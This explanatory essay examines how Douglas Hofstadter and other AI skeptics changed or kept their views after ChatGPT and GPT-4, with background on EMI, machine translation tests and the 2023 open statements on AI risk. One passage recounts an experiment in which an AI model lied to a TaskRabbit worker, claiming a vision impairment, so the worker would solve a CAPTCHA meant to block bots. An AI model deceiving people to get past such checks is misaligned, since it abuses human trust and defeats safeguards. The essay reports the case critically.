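# Skeptics of machine intelligence who were alarmed by GPT-4, and what their changes of mind show

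## What the skeptics doubted, and what appeared in 2022 and 2023

Skeptics of machine intelligence doubt that computers can match human thought, or that they will do so soon. Several senior scientists and philosophers had held some version of this view for decades. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, some of them publicly changed their minds, and a few became frightened.

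Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, is the clearest case. His book on minds and self-reference, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), drew many of its readers into AI, and in 2023 he described the speed of progress as terrifying. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University who had long argued that minds arise from mindless physical parts, was instead alarmed by the prospect of machines that pass as people. Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, revised his opinion in 2026 but stayed calm. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who did her doctorate under Hofstadter, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, looked at the same models and kept their doubts.

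### Doubt in principle and doubt about timing

Some skeptics have doubted in principle that a machine could ever think as humans do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s on that human intelligence rests on bodily skill and a feel for situations, which nobody can write down as rules for a computer. Another philosopher, John Searle, argued in 1980 that a program can handle symbols correctly without understanding them, much as a person with a good enough rulebook could answer notes in Chinese without knowing Chinese. The physicist Roger Penrose held in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that Gödel's theorem, a result in logic about what formal systems cannot prove, points to something in human thought that no program could capture but that exotic physics in the brain could. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, calls Penrose's argument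 incorrect and says most experts agree.

Doubt about timing is milder. It grants that machines could match human thought, and puts the date in the distant future. The people studied here mostly doubted the timing. Hofstadter, for instance, traces the self to what he calls a strange loop, a structure that refers to itself, and nothing in that account requires the structure to be made of neurons. (Marcus is a less tidy fit, since he objects to the method as much as to the date.)

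A working machine can count against some of these doubts but not others. Searle's argument allows for a program that answers perfectly, so someone who accepts it could spend a week with GPT-4 and keep the same view without contradicting themselves. Someone who had said "not in my lifetime", however, made a forecast that can turn out to be wrong.

### What a large language model does

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text. A neural network consists of many simple numerical units that loosely imitate brain cells.

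The software first cuts a passage into tokens, which are words or bits of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers go through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from the other tokens so far and multiplies the result by stored numbers called weights. A big model has billions of weights. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a trained model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris".

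An untrained model assigns probabilities to the next token arbitrarily, because its weights start out random. In training, a program runs the model on real text and scores each prediction. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. To produce text, the software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage, and runs the model again on the longer passage. Chatbot developers add a further round of training on answers that people have rated.

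Nobody supplies a dictionary or a grammar. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) recalls that in 1983 he assumed, like most people in AI, that humans would have to build the link between words and meanings into a machine by hand. That assumption turned out to be wrong. Wright quotes a 2018 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that a system works much better with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" put in by people.

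The path signals take through a language model also matters for Hofstadter's case. When producing one token, the model is a feed-forward network, so signals pass from input to output and never circle back. The only loop is outside the network, where each new token is added to the input for the next run, and Aaronson does not count this as self-reference ("just dynamical feedback"). One can argue that a strange loop emerges somewhere in the process, but engineers did not have to build one in.

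### The surprises of 2022 and 2023

Murray (2023), writing for the University of California, reports that more than 100 million people were using ChatGPT by January 2023, two months after its release. This popularity explains why people who had paid no attention to earlier models, such as GPT-3 in 2020, suddenly encountered one, though it is little evidence of intelligence.

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, tested the models on classic questions for "theory of mind", the ability to work out what somebody else believes or feels. GPT-3 answered 40% of them correctly, and GPT-4, as Wright reports, answered 95%. Classic questions have been in print for years, so some of GPT-4's score may come from text in its training data. But GPT-3 was presumably trained on much of the same text, and it did far worse.

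Wright also retells an experiment from early 2023 in which researchers had an AI model hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker grew suspicious and asked whether the client was a robot. The model replied that it was not and that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Nobody had programmed the lie, but a single exchange staged by researchers can't show how often a model would deceive anyone on its own.

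Models have since become much more capable. In September 2026, Aaronson wrote that AI now does better than most people at most intellectual tasks whose results can be clearly judged.

### Capability, understanding and risk

Skeptics who say they have changed their minds about AI may be revising any of three kinds of claim. A capability claim is about what machines can do, now or soon. An understanding claim is about whether a machine thinks, understands or has some consciousness. A risk claim is that AI could cause grave harm, up to human extinction.

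People often infer that a machine is dangerous from the fact that it is capable, without arguing for the step in between. A chess player who said in 1990 that no computer would beat the world champion for a century would have had to give up that claim completely in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but would have had no new reason to fear chess computers. Getting from ability to danger takes further premises, for instance that a system will pursue aims nobody intended, or that people will use it to do harm, and that no one will stop this in time. Such premises are easier to believe about a language model, which is far more general than Deep Blue, but someone still has to argue for them.

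A skeptic can change their mind about what machines can do without changing their mind about whether machines understand. Aaronson concedes about as much on capability as anyone could, but in the same essay he calls consciousness extremely mysterious and allows that Hofstadter or even Penrose might yet be right about it. A skeptic can also worry about risk while conceding very little on capability, as one of the five did within two weeks of GPT-4's release.

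### The two open statements of 2023

That was Marcus, and the occasion was an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, is dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories would not. Developers were to use the time to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit. The letter warned of dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than a thousand people signed within days, and the Institute now counts 31,810 signatures.

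The letter's list of worries was so broad that people could sign it for incompatible reasons. In *A temporary pause on training extra*, Marcus announced that he had signed but said he had no hand in the drafting. He also objected to its central phrase, asking how anyone would know what counts as more powerful than GPT-4 when OpenAI had published no details of its architecture or training data. He supported the letter's spirit, which he took to be caution. His stated reason, in Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023), was misinformation, which he feared would make the 2024 election a "train wreck". A machine can do that kind of damage without being very clever, as long as it is fluent and cheap.

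In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson asked the signatories whether their case for a pause would have applied equally to the printing press or radio. The worry about large volumes of easily produced falsehoods may well have applied to both, but it is harder to say the same of the worry about losing control to machines more intelligent than their makers. The letter made headlines but, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, had no effect on the industry's pace.

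The second statement, the *Statement on AI Risk*, came on 30 May from another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. Its single sentence of 22 words calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and proposes no pause or other measure. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers that day. They included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had not signed the March letter and had complained that it lacked technical nuance. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that the new statement was hardly more nuanced.

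Of the five skeptics, Marcus signed the March letter and Dennett signed the May statement. The March list initially included false names, and commenters in the forum thread *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* spotted several, including that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Marcus confirmed his own signature. The organizers of the May statement checked each signer by email or in person, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

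Hofstadter, Knuth, Mitchell and Dennett do not appear among the prominent early signers of the March letter. The hundreds of names that the Center displays under the May statement do not include Hofstadter, Knuth, Mitchell or Marcus. This doesn't quite prove that they never signed, because the March list kept growing for months and the May page has a button that loads more names.

Even so, the signatures are a poor guide to how alarmed each person was. Hofstadter, the most frightened of the five, is not among the names given here for either list. Marcus, who thought the models unreliable, wanted a pause. Dennett signed a one-sentence statement about extinction in the same month that he published a different warning, about the "counterfeit people" described in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, which he thought endangered economies and human freedom.

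A signature on the May statement does not reliably show even that the signer believed its claim about risk. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, then explained a few days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a danger "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and the headlines surprised him.

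### Why Hinton and Bengio are a different kind of case

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the first two names on the May list, may seem to belong with Hofstadter among the famous scientists whom ChatGPT frightened. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) reported that Hinton, on leaving Google in May 2023, said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people, and now thought they were very close. His reason was that many copies of a digital model can learn separately and share the results at once, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned.

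But Hinton had never doubted the method. When Wright interviewed him in 1983, mainstream AI programs reasoned by manipulating symbols, and Hinton was already promoting neural networks as an alternative. Bengio's record is similar. As WNYC Studios said when introducing him, most scientists thought neural networks would never really work, and he was one of the few who persevered. His work helped build the foundation for ChatGPT. He signed the March letter as well as the May statement.

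So Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about how soon machine intelligence would arrive, and therefore about how dangerous it was. ChatGPT showed that their own research program had succeeded sooner than they expected. For Hofstadter, it was evidence against a view of the mind he had defended since the 1970s, so he had to revise much more of what he believed.

That does not make the founders' alarm worth less. They know how these systems work better than Hofstadter does, and Hinton told the *New York Times* that he regretted his life's work, an uncomfortable thing to say at 75. A cynic might answer that calling one's invention a threat to humanity also makes it sound important. But the founders' expertise does not settle the matter, because LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with both of them for the same work on neural networks, remained an optimist.

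## Douglas Hofstadter before 2023: public doubt and private fear

Hofstadter's doubts about AI came from his theory of the mind, which began with a proof in mathematical logic. According to *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, a 2013 *Atlantic* profile, he first set the idea down in a letter to a friend, decided after thirty handwritten pages not to send it, and seven years later had a 777-page book, *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. It won the Pulitzer Prize for general nonfiction in 1980.

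### Strange loops and analogies

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel gave every formula of arithmetic its own code number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about formulas. This let him build a sentence of arithmetic about itself, usually called G, that amounts to "this system contains no proof of G". If the system proves only true statements, it can't prove G, because a proof would make G false. G is therefore true, since it states that it has no proof in the system.

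G is one of Hofstadter's strange loops, in which someone moving through the levels of a system unexpectedly ends up back at the start. Another is a Bach canon that climbs from C minor to D minor, then E minor, and returns to C minor after six such steps. A third is a print by M. C. Escher in which two hands draw each other.

Hofstadter thinks the self is a loop of this sort in the brain. Neurons fire at the low level, and patterns of firing make up higher-level symbols that stand for dogs, Tuesdays, other people and so on. One symbol stands for the brain's owner. It affects what the owner does, and what the owner does changes the symbol. The science writer John Horgan describes the full picture as loops stacked on loops, from particles through genes and neurons up to concepts and meaning. In a 2008 interview with the book reviewer Tal Cohen, Hofstadter said that wherever the pattern exists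 in fine enough detail, it is the soul itself and no "mere simulation".

The other half of the theory is that people always think by finding parallels with things they already know. Hofstadter, who has spent most of his career studying analogy, draws this conclusion in a passage of *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007) quoted by Numéro Cinq (2010). He uses "analogy" much more broadly than school tests do. For example, a person who calls a new scandal "something-gate" has seen an abstract resemblance to Watergate, though the people and the facts are all different.

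Both halves gave him reasons to expect slow progress. A program that thought like a person would need concepts flexible enough to apply to new situations, as well as a rich model of itself, and nobody in the 1970s knew how to build either.

### The chess forecast

Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter listed ten questions about AI and speculated on the answers. One was whether chess programs would ever be able to beat anyone. He thought not, because a program that good would have general intelligence, and it might turn down a game if it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

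Melanie Mitchell gives the background to Hofstadter's views on computer chess in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). In the mid-1970s the best chess programs played like good amateurs. Hofstadter had befriended Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion who had studied how experts differ from programs. Experts recognize at a glance what kind of position they are looking at and what strategy it calls for, whereas programs search through possible moves. Hearst argued that no program could reach the top level of chess without the expert's kind of perception, and Hofstadter believed him.

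Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 came from that kind of grinding, on very fast hardware. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, had already called the forecast disproved after an earlier match, which Kasparov won. Davis wrote that the program could produce superb moves but could not have answered the question "What is checkmate?" He still thought Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak, and Deep Blue could not abstract in a comparable way. Davis added that the point would stand even if a later program overcame this advantage. This defense is weak, because Kasparov's win gives little support to a point that would have stood whoever won.

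Hofstadter's claim that unbeatable chess requires general intelligence failed in 1997. In an essay published in 2002, he wrote that Deep Blue had shown chess to be more mechanical than people had realized, much as earlier computers had done for calculating digits of π, and that he did not feel particularly threatened. But Mitchell reports that improving chess programs had given him his first doubts about the short-term prospects of AI, and that by 2014 he was calling his forecast "dead wrong".

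### EMI and the music faculty

Hofstadter cared much more about music. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he speculated about whether a program would ever write beautiful music, and he quoted the passage again in an essay excerpted on the web page *Douglas Hofstadter is discussing music and artificial intelligence* (2006). He did not expect such programs to produce new kinds of beauty for a long time. He called the idea that a cheap mail-order box might soon produce pieces worthy of Chopin or Bach "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". He thought a program would first have to make its own way through the world and learn what joy and loneliness feel like.

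David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, was meanwhile building something much closer to the box. According to Pacific Standard's *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer*, Cope took a commission for an opera in 1980, spent the money on food and clothes for his family of six, and then found he couldn't compose. In 1981 he started work on a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI.

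Hofstadter summarizes EMI's method in *Sounds Like Bach*, an essay that the magazine Outlook India published, as "chop up; reassemble". The program takes in a set of pieces by one composer, cuts them into fragments, and joins the fragments into a new piece under two main constraints. Each voice must flow from note to note much as it does in the originals, and each fragment must sit at a similar place in the whole. He compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where a piece has to fit its neighbors and also make sense in the picture. (The real program has many more mechanisms than this.)

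In the spring of 1995 Hofstadter came across an EMI mazurka in one of Cope's books and played it on his piano. In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, he recalls that he knew all of Chopin's fifty or sixty mazurkas well and was sure nobody could fool him. He noticed a few glitches and was not certain he would have accepted the piece as a lost work by Chopin, but he would easily have believed that a music student who loved Chopin had written it. The piece seemed to him to express something, and he was "truly shaken". He says in the Outlook India essay that he would have given EMI little or no attention if he had only read about how it worked.

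He then began testing other people. In October 1997 he presided over a contest at the University of Oregon, which George Johnson described in a *New York Times* article that is available online as *Silicon Bach* (1998). The pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in Bach's style, one by Bach, one by EMI and one by Steven Larson, Kerner's husband, who taught music theory at the university. The audience decided that EMI's piece was by Bach and that Larson's was by the computer.

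In his lectures, Hofstadter usually played a handful of short two-voice pieces, told the audience that at least one was by Bach and at least one by EMI, and asked for a vote. About two thirds of the listeners typically picked out the real Bach, but people who cannot hear any difference still guess right some of the time. If there are two pieces, a fraction *k* of the audience can tell them apart, and the rest guess at random, the share of right answers is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which equals two thirds when *k* is only one third.

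The lecture that Hofstadter retold most often took place at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, in 1999 (the date given in Metanexus' *Is Music Dead?*). The audience heard two mazurkas, one by Chopin and one by EMI. By Hofstadter's account, nearly all of the composition and music-theory faculty thought that EMI's mazurka was by Chopin and that Chopin's was by the computer. One listener, whom Mitchell quotes, found grace and charm in the real Chopin, which was played first, but not Chopin's degree of invention. Kala Pierson, a student who also got it wrong, wrote to Hofstadter about a collective gasp followed by "delighted horror".

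The experts voted only once, on one pair of pieces, and Hofstadter gives no count. The result is still odd, because experts who could not hear a difference should have split about evenly. Perhaps recombining a composer's habits produces a piece more typical of the composer than a little-known genuine one. Length also matters, since Hofstadter told Johnson that three seconds of EMI sounded to him like Bach, while twenty or thirty seconds sounded like random lines from a Keats sonnet.

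Most of Hofstadter's audiences were not upset, which surprised him. He had long been convinced that people are machines, but it troubled him that such a simple machine could produce the kind of music he had always taken as a message from one soul to another. He thought the explanation might be that Chopin, music or the human mind was shallower than he had believed, and he called the last possibility "the ultimate affront to human dignity".

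Read literally, Hofstadter's forecast about music held up better than the one about chess, though his scorn for the music box was harder to maintain. EMI imitated existing styles and so produced no new kind of beauty, and Hofstadter told Johnson that he took a little comfort from this.

### From a Stanford lecture hall to a Google conference room

Hofstadter's worries were public. Johnson reported in 1997 that EMI had left him "baffled and troubled", and on 1 April 2000 Hofstadter brought his wider worry about AI to a large audience at Stanford, in a free public symposium he organized called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Engelbart (2000) forwarded the announcement to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. The symposium was prompted by two recent books, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who both expected computers to overtake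 people intellectually and emotionally within the coming century. The announcement described their scenarios as surrealistic and often shocking, but the books as "not the works of crackpots".

The speakers included Kurzweil, Moravec and Bill Joy, the chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, who feared self-reproducing machines that nobody could control. John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, also spoke, and his manner suggested to one listener that he found the whole discussion premature. That listener's report, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, puts the crowd at 700 to 800 and calls the event the second of its kind. Hofstadter told the audience that he had organized it for selfish reasons, to make sense of the matter for himself. He also admitted that he had left out people who think intelligence requires a biological brain, because he did not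 want another debate on whether a machine could be conscious at all. Afterwards he said he had heard nothing new of the kind he was looking for.

In 2008 Hofstadter was still saying such things in public. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* quoted an interview in which he said he preferred a world where computers were "still very very stupid". He thought that if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass, it would mean the end of human life.

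The Google meeting of May 2014 was private. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who helped lead the company's machine-intelligence work, had invited Hofstadter to talk with about twenty engineers, and Mitchell came along. Several engineers said that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had drawn them into AI. Hofstadter then told them that he was terrified. He went through chess, EMI and the Eastman vote. He said that Kurzweil's scenarios had frightened him even though he was very skeptical of them, because Kurzweil might be wrong about the timescale but right about the rest. He also said he was horrified that people were "rushing ahead blindly and deliriously" in building such systems.

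Mitchell, who was at the meeting and had known Hofstadter for decades, says in a note that the quotations come from an interview she did with him afterward and that they match the content and tone of what he said at the meeting. She writes that the engineers looked mystified and even embarrassed. Several of them expected human-level AI within thirty years and saw nothing terrifying in it.

According to Mitchell, Hofstadter's main fear was that intelligence, creativity and perhaps consciousness would prove too easy to produce, and that what he valued most in people would come down to a "bag of tricks". In her account, this worried him more than AI becoming too smart, too malicious or too useful. He had already expressed much the same fear about EMI in print.

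### "His car and her car"

Hofstadter (2018) sounded much more confident in *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, an essay published in the *Atlantic* on 30 January 2018. He set out to check reports that neural networks had transformed machine translation and might soon reduce human translators to fixing glitches.

Hofstadter's first test was a remark about a couple who own two of everything: his car and her car, his towels and her towels, his library and hers. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner. *Voiture* (car) is feminine, so both "his car" and "her car" become *sa voiture*, and a translator has to mark the difference in some other way. Google Translate produced *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which loses the distinction. Hofstadter then wrote a French version that keeps it, using *sa voiture à elle* for her car and *sa voiture à lui* for his, and had the program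 translate this back into English. It returned "his own car and his own car", and used "his" for all the towels and libraries as well.

A reader who knows that couples sometimes have "his" and "hers" towels understands the sentence at once. Hofstadter thought the program lacked this knowledge and did not even know that words stand for things. He found similar failures in German and worse ones in Chinese, where the program translated the name of a man called Zhongshu as "the book". He denied picking passages to make the program look bad, and said it blundered on nearly every paragraph he tried from the books he was reading.

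Critics rarely disputed the blunders. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), a blog reply, argued that he was badly wrong on other points but agreed that the program usually fell short of even good human translators. Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018) criticized him for faulting the program for not translating as well as he did, which fairly describes his standard.

A friend had asked Hofstadter whether a database a million or a billion times larger would solve the problem. He predicted in the essay that it would not, because more data would not give a program the ideas it lacked. He believed that machines as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as humans were "still extremely far away".

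The forecast about translation was soon out of date. In April 2022, Davis's running collection of test sentences, *Google Translate fails on simple sentences* (2022), recorded steady improvement, although the best systems still failed on many easy sentences. Two months later, Hofstadter himself wrote that neural networks translated complex, highly idiomatic passages in a split second.

The essay expresses a lot of fear, which readers who remember it as a plain dismissal tend to forget. Hofstadter wrote that his respect for the human mind would be shaken if machines replaced human translators. He tested translation programs partly out of terror that this "nightmare" was near and partly in the hope of reassuring himself. After estimating how far off it was, he added that this was at least what he fervently hoped. A person who hopes to see a program fail may stop testing it too soon.

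### Fried eggs and the Andromeda galaxy

The remark about idiomatic translation comes from his next public verdict, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in *The Economist* on 9 June 2022. Hofstadter opened with a list of achievements he had never expected, or wished, to see in his lifetime, then argued that GPT-3 was hollow. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked it nonsensical questions, and it had answered them. According to its answers, the world record for walking across the English Channel was 18 hours and 33 minutes, and someone had transported the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt for the second time in October 2016. Fried eggs typically ate toast and fruit for breakfast, and a grain of salt dropped on the Andromeda galaxy would break it into an infinite number of parts. When asked why President Obama did not have a prime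 number of friends, GPT-3 answered, "because he is not a prime number".

Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. But a language model produces plausible continuations of text, and the plausible continuation of a serious question is a serious answer. Each invented answer also makes another more likely, because the model is then continuing a text in which silly questions get straight answers.

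*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* tested this explanation by telling GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense questions and to answer the real ones, with a coin flip deciding which kind to ask each time. In a single attempt, the model reliably distinguished Hofstadter and Bender's questions from sensible ones. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski got a similar result, reported in slides on the National Academies website. Told to reply "Nonsense" where appropriate, GPT-3 did so for the questions about the Channel and the Golden Gate Bridge.

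One commenter on the first of these tests objected that the instruction gives the model most of what it needs to spot nonsense. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model should initially give one a very low probability, perhaps 1 in 10,000. After a warning that some questions will be nonsense, that probability might be 1 in 3. To reach 80% confidence that a question is nonsense, the unwarned model needs evidence about 40,000 times as likely if the question is nonsense as if it is sensible. The warned model needs a factor of only 8, which simple cues could supply, such as "Obama" and "prime number" appearing in the same sentence. Another commenter found that GPT-3, under the same instruction, also said "yo be real" to an obscure but sensible question about the great-grandparents of President Warren Harding. A third reran those questions with different settings and got much better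 answers.

ChatGPT, released less than six months after the essay, made much of this argument moot. Commenters reported that it handled Hofstadter's examples correctly without being warned about them, though it still made things up on other subjects. But Hofstadter's main claim was about consciousness, which in his view requires a system to know itself as well as people know themselves. ChatGPT's better answers did not settle whether it met that requirement.

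Hofstadter wrote that such a system was "at least decades away". He asked readers not to hold him to this, because his record of prediction was not impressive and the world was changing faster than he had ever expected.

### When did Hofstadter change his mind?

About a year after the *Economist* essay, Hofstadter said in an interview that machines might very soon be far more intelligent than people. Many readers took this for a sudden conversion. The essayist who writes as gwern did too at first, and thought the contrast was so sharp that the interview might be a prank. After reading Mitchell's account of the Google meeting, gwern concluded that Hofstadter had been voicing these worries in private for at least a decade, starting around the time of Deep Blue, while remaining dismissive in public. On this reading, ChatGPT and GPT-4 finally led him to express those worries publicly in 2023.

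The record supports gwern's account of how long Hofstadter had been afraid, but the fear was never very private. Hofstadter had lectured around the United States and Canada about how much EMI disturbed him, published essays on it, and filled a hall at Stanford. Even the Google speech had been in print since 2019.

The other reading is that Hofstadter's fear and his forecast were separate. The fear was about human worth, because he thought that if simple machinery could do what Chopin did, then people were shallower than he had believed. He could have held that fear for decades while thinking that no machine would come close in his lifetime. On this reading, his belief about timing changed in 2023, and that made the old fear immediate.

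The two readings differ most over what Hofstadter said about timing when he was not writing for the public. If gwern is right, he should have sounded less skeptical in those settings, and mostly he did not. At Google he called himself very skeptical of Kurzweil's scenarios, though he would not rule them out. Mitchell said in a 2022 podcast that Hofstadter had not thought they would happen but had worried anyway. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, described private emails about language models in which Hofstadter, Marcus, Davis and the psychologist Steven Pinker were on the whole more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Hofstadter took the same position in his *Economist* essay that month.

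This favors the second reading, though the evidence is thin because all three reports are secondhand and none gives a date when he expected human-level AI. It also means that part of the change was quick. In June 2022 he put machine consciousness at least decades away. Consciousness is a stricter standard than intelligence, so the two forecasts don't flatly contradict each other, but nothing he wrote in 2022 suggests that he expected machines to overtake people within a few years.

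Hofstadter's 2002 essay shows why his later change of mind hurt so much. He wrote that he could imagine thought and feeling in silicon as easily as in carbon, but did not expect full human intelligence to emerge from anything with a far simpler architecture than the brain's. As long as he believed this, he had to assume that an impressive program with a simple design lacked real understanding somewhere, and he looked for the gaps with tests involving French towels and fried eggs. If he stopped finding them, he would have to conclude that the human mind was simpler than he had thought, the same possibility that had frightened him about EMI.

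## Douglas Hofstadter in 2023: what he said had changed his mind

By the summer of 2023 Hofstadter was still finding gaps, but they no longer reassured him. He explained why most fully in two conversations. The first was with Amy Jo Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*, an episode of her podcast Getting2Alpha released on 29 June. The setting was friendly because Kim's partner, Scott Kim, had known Hofstadter since 1975, and about half of the forty minutes went to how he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The second was with the *New York Times* columnist David Brooks, who heard the episode, phoned Hofstadter to ask what was going on, and published parts of the call in his column of 13 July.

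### From meaning to consciousness

The main argument goes back to a program Hofstadter wrote in the mid-1960s to produce random sentences. It picked a random path through a network of grammar rules and filled the slots for nouns, verbs and so on with random words. Some of the results were long and funny, and a few sounded fairly meaningful. He wondered how they differed from his own sentences and decided that his had meaning behind them.

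Hofstadter held that symbols have meaning when they track something in the world, which requires their use to correspond consistently to real things over a long time. The words in the random-sentence program did not track anything. His model for this kind of tracking was Gödel's proof, in which a formula about numbers parallels a fact about formulas so closely that a reader can take it to be about formulas. If meaning requires only this kind of parallel, the symbols can be in a brain or in a computer.

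Hofstadter told Kim that current systems do track the world "a great deal", though he did not think they did so reliably. He had recently seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which is false for *n* = 1. But the nonsense was becoming rarer and much of the rest was coherent, so he felt he had to start granting that the symbols meant something. He reasoned that if there is meaning, there are ideas; if ideas, thinking; and if thinking, some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said we don't know where we are on it.

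Many critics reject the claim about meaning. *Does Writing have a Future?* summarizes the best-known objection, which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others made in 2021 when they called language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that the models produce plausible sequences of words without understanding any of them. On this view, the models' words are connected only to other words. "Paris" appears in the right places because the people who wrote the training text knew something about Paris. An encyclopedia's sentences also describe the world accurately, but nobody thinks the encyclopedia means anything by them.

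Hofstadter can partly answer this. An encyclopedia can't respond to a question its writers never thought of, whereas a model that gives sensible answers about an unfamiliar situation must contain something that corresponds to how such situations work. His earlier questions about French towels and fried eggs tested for this correspondence, and the programs failed. He could therefore change his mind between 2018 and 2023 without changing his theory of meaning, because the test results had changed. Searle would not be persuaded, since the person with the rulebook also gives fitting answers in Chinese. Searle's opponents reply that the person and the rulebook together understand Chinese, and the two sides have been arguing about this since 1980.

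The step from meaning to ideas needs more support than Hofstadter gave it on the podcast. The mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature more reliably than GPT-4 tracks anything, but a thermometer has no ideas. A system that has an idea should presumably be able to apply it to new cases.

On the phone with Brooks, Hofstadter described intelligence as finding the essence of a situation, which means ignoring nearly everything else about it. People mostly do this by analogy. Brooks gives the example of a columnist who hears that a friend skipped his column and replies that he never wanted the friend to read it. Most listeners will think "sour grapes". Hofstadter said that AI could not reliably do this two years earlier, but now it was doing it all the time.

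This is probably the most expert judgment in either conversation, because analogy is Hofstadter's field. But the example is a weak test. "Sour grapes" comes from one of Aesop's fables and has had a name for centuries, so any large body of text contains many instances of it. A resemblance that nobody had named would be better evidence, but Hofstadter didn't describe testing one in either conversation.

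Most people who accept that a machine has ideas will also call its use of them thinking. Brooks resisted this, telling Hofstadter that the bots were only piggybacking on human thought and had none of the emotional experience through which people learn. But his objection concerns how the machine got its ideas, and people also get many of their ideas from others.

Hofstadter gave the least support for the step from thinking to consciousness. He has long held that consciousness comes in degrees, with a bee having a little, a dog more, an infant still more and an adult the most, and that anything that thinks has some. He did not argue for this in either conversation. Someone can accept that a machine thinks and still deny that being that machine feels like anything. He also never mentioned a strange loop in the argument, which is surprising because in his books the loop is what makes a self.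 A system could track the world in great detail without having a symbol for itself.

Hofstadter discussed the self separately, using a pharmacy's automated phone line as his example. The recorded voice says "Gotcha" when a caller asks for a refill, but he had no sense of an "I" behind it. He felt there was something more with GPT-4, and he worried that machines were becoming real selves "right now". He didn't say what GPT-4 had done to give him this feeling.

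A chain like this is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a reader thinks it 80% likely that the symbols have meaning, and thinks each later step is also 80% likely if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four claims are true is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. But "some degree of consciousness" is a modest conclusion, since a machine could have less consciousness than a bee and still meet it. It is even compatible with his claim of June 2022 that machines were decades away from knowing themselves as well as people do.

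Most of his fear doesn't depend on this argument. A machine that can outthink people can do so whether or not it is conscious.

### The barriers that fell

Hofstadter learned to program at 15, around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program and a corrected program still did only what its author had literally told it to do. AI seemed to him to be the art of making very rigid systems behave as if they were fluid. He saw no reason in principle why machines could not rival human intelligence, but he thought it would take hundreds of years, and he never imagined that they would surpass it. He pictured them creeping up on the human level from below. (Why they should stop there is unclear. A machine that can match a person can presumably be run faster, or given more memory.)

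Then, Hofstadter said, things that computers should not have been able to do "started toppling". He listed Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov, programs that beat some of the best Go players, better machine translation, sensible answers to difficult questions in ordinary language, and poetry. He said that the collapse of one's core beliefs is traumatic, especially when it suggests that machines will soon eclipse humans.

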